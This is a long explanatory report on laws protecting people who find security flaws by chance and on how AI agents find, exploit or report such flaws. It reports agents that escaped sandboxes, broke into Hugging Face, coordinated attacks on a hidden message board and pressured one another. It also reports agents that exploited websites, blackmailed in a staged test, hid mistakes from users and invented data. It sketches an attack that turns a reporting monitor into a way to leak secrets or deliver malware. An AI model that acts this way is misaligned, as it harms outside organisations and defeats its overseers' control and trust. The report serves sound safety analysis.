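Belgium has protected well-meaning finders since 2023. The current rule, in article 23 of its cybersecurity law, requires finders to report promptly to the national cybersecurity centre, intend no harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate. Poland exempts people who act only to secure systems. Petersen and colleagues consider its approach the most liberal of those they compared.

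Portugal's government published its newer protection in December 2025, and Cruz Santos (2026), in *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*, gives 3 April 2026 as the decree's effective date. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) describes an exemption for otherwise criminal acts, such as unauthorised access, if their sole purpose is to identify vulnerabilities and improve security. Researchers must not seek economic advantage or violate protected personal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. They must also cause no damage and report promptly.

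The words "solely" and "exclusively" matter a great deal for chance discoveries. Portugal and Poland require the finder to act only for the sake of security, which the German programmer would have had trouble showing because he was tracing a client's bug. He could more easily have met Belgium's condition that the finder must not intend harm. But he would still have had to report to the authorities and justify each step as necessary, and the screenshots might have been a problem there too.

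Germany came close to adopting a test that would have served accidental finders badly. The justice ministry's draft law, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024), was meant to stop criminal law from deterring acts that benefit society. University of Bonn's *Die Reform des 'Hackerparagraphen'* lists the test's three conditions. The finder had to intend to detect a security flaw, report it to someone responsible and do only what detecting it required.

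The programmer first connected to find the cause of an error, so he would probably have failed the draft's first condition. He might have met it a few minutes later, when he took screenshots to document the flaw. The draft could therefore have protected taking the screenshots, which the Aachen judges held against him, while leaving the first connection a crime, even though the judges were prepared to forgive it.

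The draft did not become law. The present government's coalition agreement promises legal certainty for security research, but in August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still waiting for the reform. Support for it is fairly broad. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, uses its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025, still current in June 2026), to ask the government to take up the reform again. In heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*, Claudia Plattner, who heads the national cybersecurity agency, argues that someone who points out a problem in her software should be thanked, not prosecuted.

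Telling such people from criminals is harder. As heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* points out, a real attacker could also claim to have acted with authorisation. Wittmann raised a different problem with the 2024 draft. A finder's intent may not be settled until the case reaches court, and by then the finder has already been investigated and has paid for a lawyer.

Petersen and colleagues would make intent to cause harm part of the offence, so the finder would not have to prove her good intentions. This would help incidental finders much more than the 2024 draft, because it would not require them to have been looking for a flaw. But it could also protect someone who reads a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity, since that person may not intend any harm either. Also requiring a prompt report, as Belgium does, would solve much of that problem, because people who are just nosy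 rarely report themselves.

British plans are narrower. Campaigners have pressed for reform since January 2020, according to Computer Weekly, and in May 2026 the government announced that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the proposed defence, reports that it would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 of the nearly 70,000 people who work in the sector have that accreditation.

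Researchers would also have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. Professionals object that they could not then confirm the flaw was real. An incidental finder could follow this rule more easily than most, but she would rarely have been scanning and would almost never have the accreditation. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal.

For now, British finders, like American ones, depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation, and the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Critics of the current law point out that nobody can get professional insurance on that basis.

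### Who answers for an AI agent?

All these rules assume the finder is a person. An AI agent can't stand trial or pay a fine, so any legal risk falls on the user who set the task, the operator that deployed the agent and the AI developer that trained the model.

An agent has only the permissions its user or operator can give it. A shop owner can let it into her own shop's systems, but she can't authorise it to enter another company's server, even if she has the password. An agent given the German programmer's job would probably have found the password in the program file and tried it, because connecting is a natural next step in tracing the error. It might have done this within seconds and without asking anyone. On the courts' reasoning, that access would have been as unauthorised as the programmer's.

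It is less clear whether any person would have committed a crime. Section 202a requires intent, and the basic British offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. A user who asked for a bug fix and heard about the connection only afterwards probably had neither that intent nor that knowledge. But if she reads the agent's account of what it found and then sends the agent back to collect examples, she is knowingly doing what the Aachen judges said the programmer should have stopped doing.

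An operator that knows from earlier tasks that its agents try every password they come across can't easily claim to be surprised when one of them gets into a stranger's database. The same is true of an AI developer that has seen this behaviour in testing. Failing to prevent it isn't necessarily a crime, but carelessness may be enough for a claim for damages. The courts in the Modern Solution case had no reason to consider these questions, so this is an extrapolation from rules about people.

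Good faith is even harder to assign. When a researcher uses an agent to search for flaws under a bug bounty, the purpose is hers and she can answer for it. In the web shop example, the owner wanted a faster checkout and the agent was working on that. Nobody involved had the sole purpose of finding a flaw, so Anthropic's clause and the Portuguese exemption, read literally, cover none of them.

It would be more sensible to judge what happened after the discovery. When people find flaws by chance, Petersen and colleagues consider the handling of the flaw more important than the intention behind the search. This approach suits agents too, because nobody has to decide what an agent intended. A court or vendor can check whether the agent stopped, whether someone reported the flaw and what happened to the data.

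Personal data is a particular difficulty for agents because their logs ordinarily record whatever they read, whereas the German programmer chose to take screenshots. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the strangers' details have gone there too. An operator could therefore break a rule against keeping personal data without anyone deciding to keep it. Deleting the whole log would solve that problem, but the log may be the best evidence that the agent came across the data by accident and stopped. A reasonable compromise is to remove the personal details and keep the record of the agent's steps.

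The British proposal would fit agents especially badly. Accredited researchers would have to carry out tests themselves and could not direct others to do so. According to The Record, the government had not addressed whether an AI system's work would count, so even an accredited researcher who closely supervised an agent might lose the defence.

Safe harbours for AI do not fill this gap, because they are for people who test AI products. Disclosure policies at AI companies are mostly about the same thing. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. The policies that did mention AI dealt with whether the company accepted reports of, for example, hidden instructions that hijack a model or prompts that get around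 its safety training. Such a policy may protect a person who tricks a chatbot into revealing private data, but it will not protect a chatbot that discovers a flaw in somebody's payroll software.

Anthropic's bug bounty rules address reports written by AI, but mainly to screen out bad ones. The company may close theoretical or false reports from AI tools, and it expects submitters to have validated the flaw and to provide a working proof of concept. A person therefore has to take responsibility for a flaw that an agent finds by chance, and producing the proof may require further access that nobody has authorised.

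Operators can settle part of this beforehand in a contract with the client. It can state which systems the agent may enter, that the agent must not use passwords it finds for anything beyond its task, and who decides what to do if it sees a stranger's data. The contract protects the operator against its client, but not against a vendor in Modern Solution's position, which never agreed to it.

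## What do AI agents do when they come across a flaw or a hazard?

An AI agent that comes across a flaw can tell its user, tell an outsider, say nothing or use the flaw. It can also combine some of these. For example, the web shop's agent could use the plugin's flaw and then describe it in its summary.

In the best-documented cases from 2026, agents exploited the flaws they found, but that doesn't mean exploitation is the most common response. These cases are easier to discover because a break-in sets off alarms and people investigate, whereas nobody has a reason to investigate an agent that notices a flaw and finishes its job without mentioning it. Few organisations could discover such a case afterwards. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, cites a survey by the company Salt Security in which only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace an agent's work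 from the first instruction to the final output.

### Using the flaw

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models as agents. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that stores software packages and distributes them. OpenAI ran its own copy.

On 8 May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it couldn't reach them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May. By then, some agents had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

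The more serious events happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' maximum capabilities. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. In July they used another to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material about the test. They broke into its servers using leaked credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

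The table shows when people learned of each flaw.

| Flaw | Agents first used it | OpenAI's staff noticed | Vendor heard from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory: access to the internet | 26 May | Late May, when a team saw forbidden internet access | No separate date given |
| Artifactory: administrator rights | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, compromise recognised on 5 July | 6 July |
| Artifactory: renewed access to the internet | 8 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
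| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |

OpenAI told JFrog within a day of understanding the June compromise, but by then agents had been using the flaw for ten days. Staff who investigated the 27 June alert traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. They recognised the compromise only after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and put it out of service.

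Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July and said it had already reported the flaw that let the agents out (OpenAI, 2026). JFrog had fixed the flaw by 29 July, according to Fortune (2026).

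Disclosure took much longer in another case. Cross reports that in June an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of an Australian government portal for health statistics, and that OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes message board posts in which agents told each other about a new way into a system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents used the board in the main week of the incident and about 700 joined the attack. These agents could recognise a serious flaw and describe it well enough for a stranger to use. They told other agents that were trying to exploit the flaw, while OpenAI's staff had to learn of it from alarms and an outage. Teaching the agents to write better vulnerability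 reports would not have helped much, because the problem was whom they told.

Some of the agents also recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal. Another noted that its instructions did not cover harming real systems, and paused. A different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. A group of agents may therefore also talk one of its members out of reporting a problem.

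The ExploitGym agents' behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent in a web shop would do, because their task was to look for flaws. Most of the activity also came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers use, took part too. The test was extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

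The spreadsheet agent of 8 May is more worrying for ordinary users because its task had nothing to do with security, yet it attacked the system around it when it got stuck.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes similar incidents in which its Claude models exploited basic software flaws or got around restrictions on data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives two examples from the report. Claude Mythos 5, working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher, exploited a weakness in a state agency's public website to query a database without paying the required fee. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it used a flaw in the university's server to run commands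 there.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company says the real-world effects were minimal, and it notified each government agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

In all these cases the flaw helped the agent with its task, or seemed to. The payment plugin's flaw is different because reading strangers' orders doesn't make a checkout faster. An agent that mainly wants to finish its task would have little reason to use that flaw or to mention it. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how agents handle obstacles than of what they do about flaws that don't affect their task.

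### Telling an outsider

On 18 July 2026 an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, fast models (*System Card*, 2025). Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described a murder and had a form for tips. The agent wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the website gave no description. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

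Anthropic had told the agent not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. The company thinks the agent was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The agent had not found a hazard and was not trying to warn the police about one, so this was not whistleblowing.

The case is still useful evidence about outside reports, because it shows how easily an agent can contact the authorities and how such a report looks to the people who receive it. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. A truthful anonymous warning from an agent would have looked much the same and might well have been treated the same way.

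Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay unacceptable.

Researchers have mostly studied deliberate reports to outsiders by staging wrongdoing and watching what a model does. The best-known early result is in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's testers gave the model command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take initiative or act boldly. Under those conditions it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement. In one example it wrote to regulators about falsified data from a drug trial.

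The reaction was hostile. VentureBeat quoted a co-founder of Nous Research, an open-source AI group, who asked why anyone would use such a tool when language models commonly mistake harmless requests, such as a recipe for spicy mayonnaise, for dangerous ones. Another developer objected to having an informer built in at all. This objection, unlike the first, would apply even to a model that was always right, because users want to decide for themselves what leaves their systems.

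The software developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, a test that compares models from different companies. A model processes the internal documents of a fictional healthcare company, which show that the company is concealing harm from a drug trial. The model can send email, and the test counts how often it writes to the government or the press. Browne told the model to act boldly in the service of ethical values in some runs and used much tamer wording in others. Models reported to outsiders considerably more often with the bold wording, and how often they did so varied widely between models.

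*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a 2025 study by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, staged a wider variety of misconduct and also found large differences between model families. Urging the agent to behave morally substantially raised the rate of outside reports. The rate fell when the agent had a more complex task, and also when it had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it other things to do.

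These results suggest that the web shop's agent is unlikely to write to an outsider. It has plenty of tools and a specific technical job, speeding up a checkout, and a shop owner wouldn't tell it to serve humanity. An operator could change that with a sentence in the agent's instructions. A rate from one of these tests therefore applies to a model under particular instructions, and it can't be applied to another deployment of the same model without checking what the operator wrote.

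Another reason to be cautious about applying the whistleblowing tests to security flaws is that the user or the user's employer is usually the wrongdoer in the staged cases, so the agent can't solve the problem by telling the user. The tests leave out the easier case of a shop owner with a faulty plugin, who has done nothing wrong and would want to know. They also provide little evidence about whether an agent would contact a vendor, which can repair a flaw and has no misconduct to hide.

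### Telling the user or saying nothing

For most flaws that an agent comes across by chance, the practical question is whether it tells the person it is working for. An agent that doesn't mention a flaw may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and left it out. Leaving it out would breach a duty of forthrightness, but not necessarily one of honesty.

There is good recent evidence that agents often miss hazards. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline tests. Each test had a matched control, a copy of the same situation without the feature that the report blamed for the harm. If H is that feature and h is the harm, they estimated

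τ = P(h | H present) − P(h | H absent)

The subtraction matters because some tasks cause harm even without the blamed feature, and that harm should not count as evidence against it.

One experiment recreated a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The agent has to fix a bug, but the program's tests run on the live database and destroy its contents. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

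Across all the tests, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% in the controls. In the tests of the Australian health portal incident, agents used a sign-in saved by the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but entered it in none of the 30 controls.

Most of these incidents had no attacker. Of the 72 that had caused harm in the real world, 62 involved an agent that did its assigned task and missed an ordinary danger. Wang and colleagues then added a warning after each tool result the agent received. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

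The agents generally avoided the danger once somebody had explained it, which suggests that they were not indifferent to it. But when a note gave only the fact and not its consequence, most of the harm still occurred. An agent may need to work out what a fact means before it acts on it. In the web shop, it might see another customer's name on an order page, take it for sample data and carry on without recognising the flaw.

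Warnings like these can't solve the problem of incidental findings, because somebody has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning. Two other defences are more practical. The five models caused no harm when they had to get the user's confirmation or when software tracked where data was going. Confirmation also gives the user a chance to notice a danger that the agent hasn't recognised.

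Wang and colleagues measured harm, however, not what the agents told their users. Their program checks the state of the system after a session to see whether the damage occurred. An agent that noticed the shared database, explained the danger and stopped therefore gets the same result as one that happened to fix the bug without running the tests.

A small change to their method would supply the missing figure. Researchers could give agents ordinary jobs, such as speeding up a checkout, in code that contains a real flaw unrelated to the job. The instructions would not mention security. The agent would have to read the faulty code to do its work, so it could find the flaw without a separate search. A control version would be identical except that the flaw had been repaired.

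The main result would be the share of sessions in which the agent mentions the flaw where the user will see it, such as in the final summary. A remark buried in a long log shouldn't count. The controls would show how often agents report flaws that aren't there. Without them, an agent that warns about everything would get a perfect score. Researchers would also have to record whether the agent used the flaw, contacted an outsider or repaired the flaw without telling anyone. In the payment plugin, a silent repair would protect only one shop, and only until the next update overwrote it, and the plugin's makers would never hear of the problem.

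It would help to separate noticing from telling. If n is the chance that the agent notices the flaw and t is the chance that it tells the user once it has noticed, the share of sessions with a mention is

m = n × t

A result of 30% could come from an agent that notices three flaws in ten and reports them all, or from one that notices every flaw and reports three in ten. The first agent needs to get better at security, while the second needs a clearer instruction or different training. Researchers could estimate how many flaws the agent noticed from its written reasoning, although an agent doesn't write down everything it notices. They could also ask it afterwards whether it had noticed anything wrong, but the question may prompt it to look again and find something it had missed.

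The experiment would need a fair number of sessions. If an agent never mentions the flaw in 15 sessions, the true rate at which it mentions the flaw could still be about 20%, and after 30 sessions without a mention it could be about 11%. If it mentions the flaw in 30 of 100 sessions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Even 100 sessions with one flaw would reveal little about others, so it would be better to test many flaws a few times each. The experiment should be fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues built their tests for $3.28 each and put the cost of running the whole set on a new model at between $0.54 and $47.

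Researchers could then change one thing at a time. The most informative comparison would probably be between a flaw that helps the agent finish its task and one that doesn't. If agents report the unhelpful flaw but use the helpful one without reporting it, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a good guide to how agents treat dangerous flaws, but not to how they treat most flaws they come across. Researchers could also vary the flaw's severity, since a user may reasonably not want to hear about every minor weakness.

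### When the agent suspects a test

A problem with all staged experiments is that the model may detect that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated.

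A gap that large makes an overall rate hard to interpret. If the model suspects a test in a share s of the runs, the rate that researchers observe is

6.5% × s + 55.1% × (1 − s)

This comes to about 31% if the model is suspicious in half the runs, and about 11% if it is suspicious in nine out of ten. A newer model could therefore appear much improved when it had only become better at recognising tests. The calculation assumes that suspicion itself changes the behaviour, which is likely but not certain, because the runs that the model found convincing may have differed from the others in some other way.

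It isn't clear whether a model that suspects it is being tested would report flaws more or less often. If it thinks its security awareness is being tested, it might mention every weakness it sees. In a whistleblowing test, it might hold back because it has learned that developers dislike models emailing the authorities unasked. It might also decide that a flaw in an artificial environment is part of the exercise and that exploiting it is fine.

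Anthropic has seen something close to the last of these in real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the evaluations. Anthropic explained in July that Claude had treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise.

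The models stayed deceived partly through their own errors. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most people install Python software. A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can thus behave worse, whereas in the blackmail experiment models that suspected a test behaved better.

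This explains the Hugging Face incident less well. At least some of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company outside their assigned task, and kept discussing how to do it.

Staged tests are probably more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting a rate. If a clearer instruction doubles the number of flaws an agent mentions in a test, it will probably help in real work too, unless it also makes the test easier to recognise. The 18% to 33% that Wang and colleagues measured is harder to apply to real work, although they took care not to add pressure or hints beyond those in the original reports. They chose incidents that had already gone wrong once, so agents should encounter such situations less often in ordinary work.

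Records of real work would avoid most of the problem, because an agent doing a real job is less likely to think it is in a test. Anthropic has shown that very large searches of records are feasible. After finding its fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and evaluations, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search turned up no further cases as serious as the four. Most of the agents in those transcripts presumably never had the opportunity to cause such an incident, so four in 481 million is not the rate for agents that meet a flaw.

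A similar search of coding sessions could estimate how often agents mention flaws. Security reviewers would sample finished sessions, with the users' consent, look for serious flaws in the code the agent had read, and check whether the agent had told the user. The reviewers would miss some flaws. They would also become incidental finders themselves, and would have to report any unfixed vulnerabilities they found in other people's code.

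## Whom should an AI agent tell?

AI developers mostly instruct an agent to report a flaw to the person it is working for, and discourage it from contacting anyone else unasked. Human finders normally tell the vendor first. The rules conflict when the person the agent is working for can't repair the flaw herself, as with the payment plugin.

### What developers instruct now

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants them to behave. The document gives an example very close to the web shop case. A user who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix) other bugs it notices". An order page that any stranger can read is such a bug.

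The constitution distinguishes Claude's principals, mainly the operator and the user, from third parties. Claude acts for its principals and gives weight to their instructions. It should consider third parties' interests but doesn't take instructions from them. In the web shop example, the owner is a principal, and the plugin's makers and the other shops' customers are third parties.

If Claude thinks its principals are making a mistake, it may raise the concern in the conversation, suggest an alternative, ask for more authority or decline to take part. It may also use a reporting channel that a principal with the right authority has opened to it. Some models that work inside Anthropic have such channels.

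Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, even about severe misconduct. It accepts that reporting to an outsider could be right in principle once Claude has exhausted its other options, and that a conscientious professional might do it. But it thinks Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society hasn't set up ways to handle such reports. The ACM asks more of its members, who may have to blow the whistle if their leaders ignore a danger.

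Emailing the plugin's makers about an honest mistake is hardly whistleblowing, because nobody has done anything wrong. But Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within what its principals have authorised and to take care with the information they entrust to it. So Claude should probably ask the shop's owner before contacting the plugin's makers, though the constitution does not spell this out for security flaws.

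OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leads to a similar result by ranking instructions. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the operator and then the user. Text that a model reads on a website has no authority of its own. An agent can therefore learn from a security.txt file where to send a report, but the file's invitation doesn't give it permission to send one.

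OpenAI also bars its models from adopting goals that nobody gave them, including whistleblowing and vigilantism. An agent with a long task should agree with the user on what it may do and which side effects are acceptable. It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. In an article about its approach, OpenAI describes agents that fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". An unrequested report to a vendor is such a side effect, even if it is helpful.

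Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would have mattered in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents used flaws to get around obstacles. It is less helpful to an agent that doesn't need to use a flaw and only has to decide whom to tell about it. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

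These documents describe how Anthropic and OpenAI intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, not for every specialised one.

### Telling only the user

The user can often act soonest, and the shop's owner is as entitled to hear about the flaw from an agent as from a contractor. Telling nobody else also keeps possible leaks to a minimum.

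She is also well placed to catch the agent's mistakes. If she made the "stranger's order" herself to test the shop, she will recognise it immediately. The false alarm will take a minute of her time, whereas a report to the plugin's makers would have taken their engineers an afternoon.

People also need to know what an agent will do with the information it sees before they give it access to their business. The hostile reaction to the emails Claude Opus 4 sent in staged tests suggests that many users would object to an agent writing to outsiders at all.

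The main weakness of telling only the user is that she may do nothing for anyone else. Switching the plugin off solves her own problem. She may not know that other shops use the same code, or may not want to spend an evening finding out where to report the flaw.

How much this matters depends on how many agents find the same flaw. Suppose each owner who hears about it independently has a chance q of telling the vendor. If n owners hear about it, the chance that at least one of them passes it on is

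1 − (1 − q)^n

If one in twenty owners who learn of a flaw would write to the vendor, the vendor has a 5% chance of hearing about it when one owner knows, 40% when ten know and 92% when fifty know. The one-in-twenty rate is invented, but it illustrates why telling only the user can work fairly well for a popular plugin that thousands of agents encounter, and works badly for obscure software that only one agent ever sees. Each extra owner could also leak the flaw, although at CERT/CC's illustrative odds the chance of a leak among fifty owners is only about 5%.

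The owner is more likely to report the flaw if the agent makes it easy. The agent's final summary could include a draft message to the plugin's makers and the address to send it to. The owner could then send the message without learning how disclosure works.

The report also has to reach the user. Vilius writes in *AI Agents Are Finding Bugs in Your Tools* that agents' findings currently disappear into their logs. Vilius is promoting a service that forwards such findings, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens. Long tasks are a particular concern because an agent that runs out of working memory writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that OpenAI found many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had, during training, added instructions to these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Even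 an honest summary may leave out a flaw unrelated to the task, so it would probably be safer for the agent to keep its findings in a separate list that the user can see.

Sometimes an operator's instructions bar the agent from telling the user about a flaw. Suppose the plugin's makers run the agent as a support service for shops and have told it not to discuss security problems. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude talks about, but not turn it against users. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Saying only that much to the owner might not be enough to protect the shop's customers, and an instruction to assure the owner that the plugin is safe would clearly exceed what operators may ask.

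### The AI developer as a relay

If the user does nothing, the AI developer could report the flaw. A monitor on the developer's servers would scan users' sessions for mentions of flaws in other people's software and report them to the software's maintainers.

This would solve several problems that incidental finders have. An agent that stops running after twenty minutes can't answer the vendor's questions over the next month, but the developer's security staff can, and they know how to find a contact. If a thousand agents come across the same flaw in a plugin, the developer can combine their findings into one report, which would not be possible for a thousand separate users.

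The agent's developer often has the information already, because its model processed it, and this worries some maintainers. In the oss-security archive at Openwall (2026), one maintainer pointed out that AI companies are known to train on users' prompts and results, which could make it easier for other users to find a flaw that is still under embargo. It might do less harm for someone at the developer to pass the flaw to the vendor than for the same text to remain in training data.

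Opponents of such a monitor expect it to flood maintainers with false reports. Someone who wants a security fix on their CV can already have an agent search every file of a popular program, and agents flag flaws far more often than they find real ones. That person might now check the results before sending them, whereas a monitor would send reports without anyone deciding to.

Supporters answer that the developer can filter out false alarms and duplicates. Whether this is enough depends on how many false alarms there are, and there could be many because most sessions contain nothing to report. Suppose that 1,000 of a million coding sessions reveal a serious flaw in someone else's software. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions would produce 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so only about one report in twelve would be correct.

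If a second check removes 95% of the bad reports and 10% of the good ones, 810 good reports and about 500 bad ones remain. An equally accurate third check would leave 729 good reports and 25 bad ones, which most maintainers could probably handle. But this assumes that the third check makes different mistakes from the second, and two runs of the same model may well make the same mistake about the same piece of code. The supporters are probably right that filtering can work, but it would need more than repeated runs of the model, such as a test that shows the flaw in a clean copy of the software.

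An attacker could also use the monitor to deliver malware. He could stage a session in which an agent appears to discover a flaw, and include a "proof of concept" script that takes over the computer of anyone who runs it. A maintainer would ignore such a script from an unknown email address but might trust it from a well-known AI company. If the maintainer of a widely used program ran the script, the attacker could then plant a backdoor in that program.

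Supporters reply that maintainers rarely run these scripts, because they need a description of the flaw, the file name and the line numbers, so the relay can leave the scripts out. But a proof-of-concept script is also evidence that the flaw is real, and CERT/CC often declines reports that come with neither a proof of concept nor a patch. Without the scripts, the developer's staff would have to reproduce the flaw themselves and put their own reputation behind the report.

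Leaks of users' secrets are harder to deal with. An attacker could hide text in a project that convinces the monitor that the user's password file is malicious code and that a "maintainer" urgently needs to see it. The attacker would only have to fool the monitor, not the agent doing the user's work. The trick would work even if the user had cut the agent off from the internet, because the monitor runs on the developer's servers and can send messages from there.

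The reply is that most coding agents could already leak secrets, for example by adding a network request to the program they are writing, and that this hasn't caused much trouble in practice. That is a fair answer for users who have accepted the risk, but not for those who deliberately removed it. A narrower monitor would be safer. It could report only flaws in published code and send only the product's name, version, file and line, and a description that contains nothing from the user's own files. A reviewer could check all of this against the public copy of the code. Such a monitor could report the flaw in the payment plugin if the plugin's code is public, but not a flaw on a company's private server.

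A relay also has to be willing to report, and the record on this is mixed. On 5 September 2026, one day after outside researchers published a report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents took over a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts, in which agents traded answers to their tasks and ways to escape their sandboxes. Visitors from OpenAI's network had appeared on the site on 21 June, 76 days before the acknowledgement, and the editing stopped the next day. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) wrote that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks.

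OpenAI said it had treated the episode as research to describe in its papers on model behaviour, not as a security incident. This may well be sincere, but it shows how a report can get lost inside a company because of how somebody classified it. The wiki's moderator, who had been deleting posts since June, would have wanted to know where they came from, whichever department at OpenAI handled the episode.

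On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the company intended. It aims to publish cases that help others understand how misalignment arises and where safeguards fail. It gives priority to new mechanisms, significant changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. OpenAI plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

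One of the six cases OpenAI released with the framework involved a weakness in somebody else's security. Gibson describes a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code repositories for exposed API keys, a kind of password that programs use, and used one without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as real data.

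The owner of that key needed to know it was exposed so he could replace it. OpenAI may have told him, but its new criteria concern what a case reveals about models, not who is in danger. A private warning to the key's owner and a public report for researchers serve different purposes. The web shop's agent might not qualify for the framework, because if it finds the plugin's flaw, doesn't use it and tells the owner, it has done nothing misaligned.

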